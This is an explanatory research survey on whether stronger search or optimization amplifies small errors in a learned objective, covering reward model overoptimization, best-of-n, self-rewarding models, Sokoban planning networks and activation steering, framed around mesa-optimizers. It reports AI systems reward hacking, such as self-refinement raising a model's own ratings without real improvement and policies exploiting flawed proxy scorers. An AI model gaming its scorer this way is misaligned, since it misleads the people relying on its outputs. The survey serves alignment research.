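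Self-play may explain why KataGo seldom runs into such errors by itself, since training tends to remove errors that a program's own search exploits. Wang and colleagues expected this training to remove easily discovered exploits. It does little to correct errors that ordinary self-play rarely reaches.

### Search that ends in true outcomes

In Pearl's game, deeper search went from harmful to helpful when the scorer gave exact values to some unfinished boards. In Go, more visits help most when the line of play that exposes the error is short. So whether search amplifies or corrects a scorer's errors depends largely on whether it reaches the true objective, or at least positions where the scorer is much more accurate. In the robot planners that relied on learned preferences, search never reached the true reward.

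Searching deeper can lead to worse decisions, an effect called pathology, even when there is no opponent. *Thinking Too Much*, a paper on pathfinding, describes pathology as a practical problem in that field, whereas in two-player games it appears mainly in theoretical analyses. Researchers disagree about which evaluation functions prevent it when there is no opponent. One study found that never overestimating the remaining distance was enough, while another, on the 8-puzzle, found that overestimating prevented it.

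The evidence from games is only partly reassuring about mesa-optimizers. KataGo has the correct rules for scoring a finished game, so it can be wrong only about how a game will end. A mesa-optimizer with an error in its mesa-objective would misjudge finished outcomes too. If the cleaning robot slightly overrates dark carpet, it will do so even after simulating a plan perfectly to the end. Deeper search could correct the robot's predictions of a plan's results, but the robot would still rank those results by the wrong objective.

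## Language models optimized against a learned judge of quality

No set of rules determines how good an essay or a translation is, so a search over possible texts usually has to rely on a learned judge throughout. Unlike a chess search, which can reach checkmate, it never reaches the true objective. An early example comes from machine translation, where the judge was the translation model itself.

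### Wider search in machine translation

A neural translation model writes a sentence one word at a time, giving every possible next word a probability. The model's score for a sentence is the product of its words' probabilities. There are too many possible sentences to score them all, so translation programs use beam search. At each step, they extend each partial sentence by a word and keep the $k$ most probable results. A larger $k$, or beam width, means a harder search for the sentence the model scores highest.

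Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the beam width for several language pairs. As the beam widened, translation quality rose at first and then fell, mainly because the translations became too short. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search that always finds the model's top-scoring translation. For more than half of their test sentences, that translation was empty.

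For example, suppose the model gives each of the 20 words in a good translation a probability of 0.7. The whole sentence then has a probability of $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.08%. An empty translation takes only one step, the marker that ends the sentence, so it scores higher if the model gives that marker a probability of just 0.1% at the start. This is a tiny error in the model's score, and a narrow beam search hides it by discarding the empty translation at the first step, where many other words are more probable.

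### Measuring true quality with a second reward model

Chat models usually go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. To find out whether too much of this training makes responses worse, researchers need to measure their true quality at every level of optimization, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive.

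*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded how the proxy and gold scores changed.

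One of the questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, best-of-n picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 by the proxy and 0.48 by the gold model. With 100 samples, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 by the proxy and −0.34 by the gold model. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which scored 0.95 by the proxy and 0.55 by the gold model. Gold scores for a single question are this erratic, but their average over many questions follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls.

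Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. The gain in gold score closely fits

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively, each with its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast true quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the improvement wears off. (The second formula cannot be exact near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.)

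Setting the derivative to zero gives the position and height of each peak:

| | Peak at $d =$ | Gain at the peak | Gain back to zero at $d =$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\alpha/\beta$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The best-of-n gain then peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The gain falls back to zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples. If $\beta$ were half as large, the peak would be twice as high and would occur at about 24 million samples. A moderate improvement in the proxy can therefore move the start of the decline from an ordinary number of samples to an impractical one.

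Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold scores well. Few curves in this field have passed a test on budgets that researchers hadn't examined when they chose the formula.

They suggest that the regressional form of Goodhart's law lowers $\alpha$, and expect the extremal form to account for most of $\beta$. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length even past the point where it helps. In other experiments with the same kind of prompts, they saw optimized models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

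### What moves the peak

As the proxy gets larger, $\beta$ falls smoothly, roughly following the logarithm of the number of parameters, so the peak gold score for an untested size is fairly predictable. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depends on the size of the proxy, so almost all the benefit of a larger proxy comes from the smaller $\beta$.

More data also helps, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, whereas using four times as many different comparisons gave a clear improvement. Gao and his co-authors also found weak evidence for their suspicion that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data. The robot planner gives a reason for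 caution, because the scorer with the best held-out accuracy led to the worst planning.

The capability of the optimized language model made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the difference between proxy and gold score was almost the same for both. This is evidence that a more capable system doesn't automatically exploit a flawed scorer more, though it comes from only two model sizes.

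The two optimization methods are hard to compare by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning needs far more of it to produce the same change in either score. They look more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the scores but eventually reaches a higher peak gold score. Penalizing KL divergence during training had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score available at any given divergence, although this result may depend on the training settings.

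Collecting fresh labels along the way looks more promising. Suppose training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, and the coefficients stay the same. Each round gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the total is

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

which is $\beta d\log k$ more than a single round gives. This is a calculation, not an experiment, and it must fail for large $k$ because the formula breaks down at short distances. It does agree with the robot experiment in which labelling the planner's own behaviour made hard search useful again.

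These results are also limited because they measure only how far a proxy departs from the gold model that supplied its labels. Human labels may depart from what people want, for instance when a labeller prefers a response that only appears to do what was asked. Optimization against real human feedback can therefore also go wrong in this second way, which the curves don't measure.

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on the comparisons, so the preferences are only implicit in the trained network. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimization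 and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers cannot have been the only flaw.

### How much pressure a given amount of feedback supports

Gao and his co-authors found no tidy rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one in a simplified model. The true values of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the average gain in true value satisfies

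$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The $K$ in this formula limits the gain even with a perfect scorer, because a policy that stays within $K$ nats of its starting point can raise a normally distributed value by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is the same square-root rise that Gao and his co-authors measured. The other term comes from the labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others. At best, they identify the best of the roughly $2pM$ relevant responses, and the largest of $m$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$.

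Optimization pressure beyond $K \approx \log(pM)$ is therefore useless. Since the divergence of best-of-n is roughly $\log n$, the useful number of samples grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. In the theory, exceeding this limit does no harm, because the ideal scorer gives each response its expected true value given the labels, so a response that no label covers counts as average. A trained network instead extrapolates to such responses and may rate some of them very highly. On this account, the gain levels off because there is too little data, and it turns into a loss because the network extrapolates badly.

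Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The function $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990), while $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ fitted much worse (0.803 and 0.571). The trend persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels, although $\log M$ then fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$.

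The benefit of more feedback therefore diminishes steeply. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. The measured peaks are also somewhat higher than a developer without a gold model should expect, because Aouad and his co-authors used the gold scores to find the best number of samples, while that developer has to guess where to stop.

### Best-of-n on questions with known answers

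Mathematics problems avoid the need for a gold model, because an experimenter can check the final answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combined such tests with a bound on how much best-of-n can lose. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary responses, $R$ the largest possible true reward, and $C$ a number that is larger when the original model rarely produces good responses. Up to a constant factor, and for large enough $N$, the loss compared with a good policy is at most

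$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first part is the risk that none of the $N$ samples is good, which shrinks as $N$ grows. The second part follows from the fact that best-of-$N$ can make any response at most $N$ times as likely as it was. The mean squared error on the *chosen* responses is therefore at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and the average error is at most the square root of that. For the scorer with the rare defect, whose mean squared error was 0.1, the limit on the average error at $N = 1{,}000$ is 10, and the actual score gap was 6.3.

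Even with the best choice of $N$, the loss can be on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible method would lose only about $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, these losses are roughly 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The gap arises because $N$ must be large enough to find good responses but small enough to keep the search away from responses that the scorer misjudges.

Huang and his co-authors separate the two jobs in an algorithm based on pessimism, which means distrusting high scores that have little evidence behind them. The algorithm draws $N$ responses and picks one at random, with weights that are zero below a cutoff score and rise linearly above it, as in Bakshi and Bose's cautious rule for the robot planner. A separate setting controls how concentrated the weights are, so $N$ can grow without adding optimization pressure, and the algorithm's guarantee holds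 for any sufficiently large $N$.

The table shows results for the language model Phi-3-Mini with 8,192 samples and four reward models. Each entry is the percentage change in accuracy compared with using no search. The benchmarks are GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU; and the harder problems in MATH.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-n | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
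|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the others, so the only clear damage is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model. There, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the reward model's score kept rising. With the two strongest reward models, the model was still far more accurate with 8,192 samples than with no search, and pessimism added little beyond the margins of error. The table covers only one budget, so it doesn't show whether accuracy was even higher with fewer samples.

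*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also shows accuracy on GSM8K rising and then falling as n increases in ordinary best-of-n. Its remedy is to train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the prediction is poor, the response is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score. This penalty can only catch the reward model's errors on responses that look unusual.

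Whether a result counts as a decline can also depend on the measure. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects to average true reward and favours the win rate, which is how often a response beats one from a comparison policy. If a search improves 95 answers in 100 by 1 point and makes the other 5 worse by 30, the win rate against the original answers is 95%, but the average reward falls by 0.55 points. The win rate may be the better guide for a chat assistant, but the worry about small errors in a goal is largely about the few answers that get much worse.

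### When a slightly wrong judge does no harm

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a model simple enough to solve. A system estimates a number by drawing $k$ guesses, and a judge gives higher scores to guesses closer to its own, slightly wrong estimate. If the judge's estimate is close enough to the truth, more guesses always reduce the error. For example, when the system takes the highest-scoring guess, that guess approaches the judge's estimate as $k$ grows, so the only error left is the judge's. More search therefore cannot make the loss large, as is also the case when an error has a ceiling.

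Yano and colleagues show that best-of-n can keep improving even when scores are heavy-tailed, as long as correct answers dominate the tail.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways true reward can change as the number of samples grows: it can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall from the start. They present a theorem that, for best-of-n and several related methods, any bounded true reward has at most one turning point.

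This is too strong. Suppose an answer is right if its score lies between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n is then right with probability

$$0.99^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.9999^n$$

which is 49% for one sample, 93% for six, about 6% for 500 and over 99.9% for 100,000. The curve has two turning points. The theorem needs a further condition, such as that average true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is how Gui and colleagues' result about turning points limits the curve.

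The distinction matters for the remedy that Khalaf and colleagues propose, which is to find the single point where more pressure stops helping. This requires true rewards for a sample of responses, perhaps from a judge too expensive for everyday use. They apply the method to the number of samples in best-of-n and to the temperature in soft best-of-n, which picks among the samples at random but favours high scores. At the best temperature, score and true reward are no longer correlated across the responses under the weighting at that temperature. Bakshi and Bose found the same condition for their planner.

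One controlled test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a proxy that agreed with the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, which it ranked in reverse. With the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from roughly 50 samples onwards. Another experiment in the same study used small proxies trained on up to 80,000 comparisons, with a larger reward model providing the true reward. With some of these proxies, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was to ignore the proxy.

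### Judges of unfinished solutions

In best-of-n, the verifier scores only complete answers. A verifier can also score partial solutions while the model is still working, so that the search continues only the promising ones. Some verifiers estimate from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right, and others judge each step of the reasoning.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares such searches with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently. In one setting, search guided by a step-by-step verifier scored more than 20% higher than repeated sampling with one sample, but this advantage shrank as the number of samples grew. In another, search guided by predicted outcomes fell behind repeated sampling at 4 samples and trailed it by about 20% at 32. At large budgets, guided search fell further behind on harder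 problems.

The true performance of guided search still improved as the budget grew, but more slowly. A likely reason is that the search can't recover a partial solution once it has discarded it. If a search keeps one partial solution at a time and the verifier has a 5% chance at each step of rejecting the only correct one, the chance of losing it over ten steps is about 40%. Independent samples don't carry this risk, and each new one is another chance to find the right path.

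Search under a learned judge can do better if it discards less. *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic, a network that estimates future reward, to choose where in a partial solution to try again. The language model still samples every new continuation from its ordinary distribution. In 32 small artificial decision trees, where the search used exact values instead of a critic's estimates, a larger budget improved the expected result in all 1,920 comparisons for each of two versions of the search. With a learned critic and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a larger budget improved results overall, but less consistently. At equal budgets, the search found a correct answer more often than independent sampling did, and a majority vote over its answers was also more accurate.

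They then used the search to collect training data. Across four language models, average accuracy over 32 attempts was 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points higher with this training than with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The trained models answered without search, so the search had improved what they learned. The critic's errors may have done little damage because its estimates are used to allocate samples, not to choose the final answer. A wrong estimate therefore mostly wastes samples.

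Some reported gains from search are measured by the judge's own score. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) sample a few completions of each of several partial answers, estimate how high the best scores would go with more samples, and use the remaining compute on the most promising partial answer. This yields higher reward-model scores than best-of-n with the same compute. If the reward model is flawed, though, a more efficient search also needs less compute to find answers that are scored too highly, so higher scores alone don't establish that the answers are better.

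### Models that optimize against their own judgement

The systems most similar to a mesa-optimizer use one network both to produce options and to rank them. The network is likely to make the same mistakes in both roles. If it writes an argument that contains a fallacy, it probably won't reject that fallacy when ranking, though an independent judge might.

In self-refinement, a language model drafts a text, criticizes and rates it, and revises it to get a higher rating. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model edit essays this way and compared its ratings with human ratings. Over successive revisions, the model's ratings rose without a matching improvement in the human ratings, even though nobody had trained the model to exploit its judge. How large the gap grew depended on the model's size and on how much context the writer and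 the judge shared.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a model write several responses to each prompt, score them itself, and train on the resulting preferences. Over three rounds, its win rate against a stronger model rose from about 10% to about 20%. More optimization helped here, at least over a few rounds. But another language model judged the comparisons, and the responses became much longer, which matters because such judges tend to favour longer responses.

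A model can also reward itself for consistency by treating its most common answer to a question as correct. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time, a vote over many samples is almost always right. If the two figures are reversed, the vote is almost always wrong, even though a single sample is right 30% of the time. Taking more samples therefore raises accuracy on the first kind of question and lowers it on the second. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used such votes as the reward for reinforcement learning. At first the model improved about as much as it would have with known correct answers, but with longer training it came to favour answers that were confident and wrong.

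These training studies change the judge and the writer together, so they cannot separate a harder search for existing errors from the growth of new ones. Self-refinement leaves the network fixed, but each revision also changes the text the judge reads. The old translation experiments isolate the effect of search best, because only the search varied while the network and its score stayed the same. They show that a model which translates well under a weak search can rank an empty translation above every real one. However, people chose that score for convenience, and the probability of a sentence was never meant to measure its quality. A mesa-objective shaped by training on results might not contain so crude an error.

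## Networks that learned to plan without being given a search procedure

In the robot planners and the Go programs, people wrote the search procedure and training produced the scorer. A few small networks seem to have learned the search as well, which makes them the closest available examples of a mesa-optimizer. The best-studied ones play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

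### An agent that solves more puzzles when it waits

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a Sokoban agent from reward alone, without giving it the rules of the game or a search procedure. The agent got 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for each box pushed off a target and a small amount for every step. The agent's network has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Before each move, it updates this memory by running through its three layers three times. After training, the agent solved 99% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

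To give the trained agent more time to think, the researchers made it stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level. The board doesn't change during these steps, but the network keeps updating its memory, so the number of steps acts as a search budget. This improved results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve with the extra steps.

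Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar network and tested it on 50,000 medium-difficulty levels. It solved 76.6% of them with no extra thinking steps and 81.3% with six. Adding more steps, up to 16, brought no further gain. The table compares six thinking steps with none.

| Result with six thinking steps | Share of levels |
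|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| No longer solved | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, higher reward | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, same reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, lower reward | 5.26% |
| Unsolved both times, same or higher reward | 15.14% |
| Unsolved both times, lower reward | 1.36% |

On solved levels, a higher reward means a shorter solution. Thinking longer therefore helped on at least 26% of levels and hurt on about 9%.

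The experimenter doesn't fully control how much time the agent has to think, because the agent often gains extra time by walking in circles before touching a box. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these cycles. An agent with no forced steps may therefore already be doing some of the extra thinking, so the sweep may understate how much thinking helps.

A later version of the paper also tried much longer waits on puzzles outside the training set. On most sets of levels, waiting two to four steps gave some benefit and waiting longer gave none. One level needed 128 steps, while another was solved with up to 16 steps but not with 32 or more. Such a failure could come from a flawed objective or from running the network's memory for longer than in training.

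### The plan inside the network

A network might benefit from a wait even if it doesn't plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same design. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although often with flaws such as a missing step.

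During the first few steps, the network extended several of these routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels it first laid out a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. In others it changed which box it would push to which target.

To test whether the routes control the agent's behaviour, the researchers added the probes' vectors to the network's memory. They built levels with a short and a long solution and tried to make the agent choose the long one, which it normally avoids. When they changed the final layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 28% and 4%. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the planned routes.

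The evidence that plans improve with time is weaker. Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps and found that the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate. But the probes predict what the agent will do, so their accuracy would also rise if the network were settling on a bad plan. Better evidence comes from comparing versions of the network saved during training. Versions whose plans the probes could read more accurately solved more additional levels when given time to think.

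*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism in more detail. Specific channels in the network's memory store future moves, and its learned filters extend paths square by square from both boxes and targets. The network also prunes paths that fail, which is a form of backtracking.

Nobody has yet found a mesa-objective in these networks. The 2019 definition requires an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, but a network can prune a blocked path just by detecting that it is blocked. In the later version of their paper, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained probes to read the network's estimate of future reward. A probe given the network's memory for the whole board recovered this estimate almost perfectly, probably by counting the squares the agent was going to step on. They also looked for separate values attached to competing plans but found no such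 pattern. Without a known scorer to replace with a perfect one, experimenters can't measure the shortfall as they did for the robot planners.

### Why the solve rate is not a test of the goal

A network with a slightly wrong objective could gain just as much from thinking time as one with the right objective. Suppose a level has two solutions, the first with 30 steps, of which 10 are pushes, and the second with 26 steps, of which 16 are pushes. If each step carries a penalty of 0.1, the second is better, with a total penalty of 2.6 instead of 3.0. A network that halved the penalty for steps without a push would calculate 2.0 for the first and 2.1 for the second, so it would prefer the first. More thinking would make it more likely to find both solutions and choose the worse one, but it would still solve the level.

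To detect this error, an experimenter must measure reward at several numbers of thinking steps, on levels where the true reward and the suspected, slightly wrong goal favour different plans. None of the experiments that varied the number of thinking steps used levels chosen this way. They show that the network becomes more competent with more steps, which is consistent with a perfectly learned goal and with many imperfect ones.

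The closest existing evidence is the 5.26% of levels that the agent still solved after thinking, but with a lower reward. A slightly wrong objective would produce such cases, but so would ordinary planning mistakes. In one example, the agent started with a different box after thinking and had to walk back for the one it had skipped. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues computed optimal solutions to estimate the difficulty of their levels. Those solutions could also show whether the agent's wasted steps follow a consistent pattern, such as too much walking, and whether that pattern gets stronger with more thinking time.

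On levels that the network solved only when given extra time to think, it placed the first three boxes later than it did without that time, and the fourth sooner. This is slight evidence against one possible error in its learned goal, caring too much about quick partial success, because a network with that error should place its first boxes sooner when it has more time to plan. But these levels were selected because the network succeeded on them, and success often required patience. Across all levels, it placed every box sooner on average when given the extra time.

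### Systematic and random error

Another way to look for a wrong objective is to ask whether a system's errors are consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split error into a systematic part, the squared bias, and a random part, the variance. If a system ends up at points $x_1, \dots, x_m$ with average $\bar x$, and the right answer is $b$, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \|x_i - b\|^2 = \|\bar x - b\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \|x_i - \bar x\|^2$$

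The first term on the right is the systematic part, and the second is the random part. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the random part's share of the total.

If a system is approximately aligned, the systematic part of its error should grow as it searches for longer. Suppose the best value of some quantity is 0, but the best value under the system's objective is 0.1. The system starts from random points with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and moves steadily towards 0.1.

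| Distance left to its own goal | Systematic part | Random part | Systematic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.01 | 45% |
| 1% | 0.0098 | 0.0001 | 99% |

A good optimizer removes the effect of its starting point, leaving only the error in its goal. The total error still falls almost a hundredfold here, so true value doesn't necessarily decline when the systematic part of the error grows.

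### Transformers trained to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues tested a case much like this one. They took a simple optimizer that walks downhill on a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

$$f(x) = \tfrac12 (x-b)^{\top} A\,(x-b)$$

with its lowest point at $b$. The matrix $A$ makes the bowl 50 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another. They recorded 20,000 walks of 4,096 steps each and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict each step from the current position. The transformers had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters.

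Each trained transformer then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using its own predictions throughout. It always chose its most probable output, so the random part of the error measures how much the end points vary across starting points. The researchers measured distance using $A$, so the total error is exactly twice the average value of $f$.

Larger transformers made fewer errors of both kinds, but systematic error fell much faster than random error. The random share of the error also rose during a walk at every model size, although in smaller models it levelled off once they could no longer follow the right path. It should have fallen if the transformers were approximately aligned optimizers. The researchers concluded that the transformers learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it over many steps.

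The researchers regard this as an attempt to train a mesa-optimizer, but the transformers may not be optimizers at all. Training rewarded them for copying individual steps, not for where they ended up, so they didn't need to represent $f$ or compare options. Small copying errors can accumulate over 2,048 steps even in a model that has no objective. Some of the scatter may also arise because the original optimizer always moves a distance of 0.005, so even a perfect copy would keep stepping around the lowest point instead of stopping there. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how imitation fails over long sequences than about what happens when a real optimizer has a slightly wrong goal.

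### Longer reasoning in language models

The same study measured both kinds of error in language models that reason at length before answering, including three commercial models from the first half of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The researchers gave each model every question at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety-related behaviour.

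Three comparisons involve the length of reasoning, and they don't all agree:

- On questions that took more reasoning, both kinds of error were larger, and the random part grew more steeply. These questions were also harder, so length may not have been the cause.
- For the same question, the longer half of a model's attempts had a much higher random share than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. This controls for difficulty, but an attempt may run long because it has already gone astray.
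- When the researchers raised the reasoning budget on the science questions, accuracy improved and the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Only the last comparison deliberately changes the budget, as the thinking steps do in Sokoban. Its result somewhat supports the prediction of approximate alignment, since a smaller random share of the error means a larger systematic share. But the systematic share can rise even as the amount of systematic error falls. For example, if the total error drops from 0.40 to 0.30 and the random share from 60% to 55%, the systematic error falls from 0.16 to 0.135. Testing the prediction therefore requires reporting the amounts of random and systematic error separately at each budget.

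Averaging several answers to the same question isolates the systematic part of the error more directly. With o4-mini on the science questions, the random part fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the systematic part stayed the same. A systematic error need not come from a wrong goal, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry may have learned a false fact. The researchers didn't think their tasks had meaningfully misspecified objectives, but they worry that where training objectives are poorly specified, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve.

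If a scorer overrates many different plans, each run of a search may find a different one, and the outcomes will vary. The split would count much of the resulting damage as random, even though fixed errors in the scorer caused all of it. A large random part is therefore evidence against consistent pursuit of one wrong outcome, but not against a search that exploits many small flaws in the scorer.

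## Turning up the steering strength on a model's internal representations

Bush and colleagues made a Sokoban agent take a longer route by adding vectors to its memory. Researchers do much the same to language models to make them more honest or more cheerful, and they can make the change stronger by multiplying the vector by a larger number. Raising the strength doesn't make the model search harder, and most of what goes wrong at high strengths has little to do with goals, so turning up a vector that almost captures the intended goal isn't an easy way to test whether small errors grow with harder search.

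### How activation steering works

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Activation steering changes these numbers while the network runs and leaves its parameters alone. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Run the network on examples that show some property, such as honest answers, and average its activations at one layer.
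2. Do the same for examples that lack the property or show its opposite.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector $v$.
4. On a new input, replace the activations $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$ and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. At zero nothing changes, and a negative strength pushes the other way.

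In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and co-authors used this method on something close to a goal. Their network moved a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese, which in training was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations during a run, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. They also found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location and could partly redirect the mouse by editing them.

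The vector might signal that cheese is present, or it might set how attractive cheese is. Removing it would send the mouse along the same path in either case, but only in the second would this change something like a mesa-objective. The experiments also don't show whether the network compares possible routes before the mouse moves.

### When the error stays in proportion

Suppose a steering vector is the sum of an intended direction $g$ and an error $e$. The steered activations are then

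$$h + \alpha v = h + \alpha g + \alpha e$$

so the intended change and the error grow together. If the network responds linearly, the same is true of their effects. For example, if each unit of strength produces 1 unit of the wanted effect and 0.1 units of an unwanted one, a strength of 10 produces 10 units and 1 unit. The unwanted effect is ten times as large as it was at strength 1, but it is still a tenth of the wanted effect.

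The ratio changes if one effect levels off. If the wanted effect can't exceed 5 units, the unwanted effect is 10% as large as the wanted one at strength 5, 20% at strength 10 and 40% at strength 20. The ratio can also change if the activations leave the range that the later layers handled in training, because the network may then respond in ways that can't be predicted from the effects of $g$ and $e$ at low strength.

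Search against a faulty scorer differs from steering even without either of these changes, because a larger search can find options with larger errors, while a steering vector's error is the same at every strength. With the scorer that badly overrates one option in a thousand, error made up about 6% of the winning score in a search over 10 options and about 82% in a search over 1,000.

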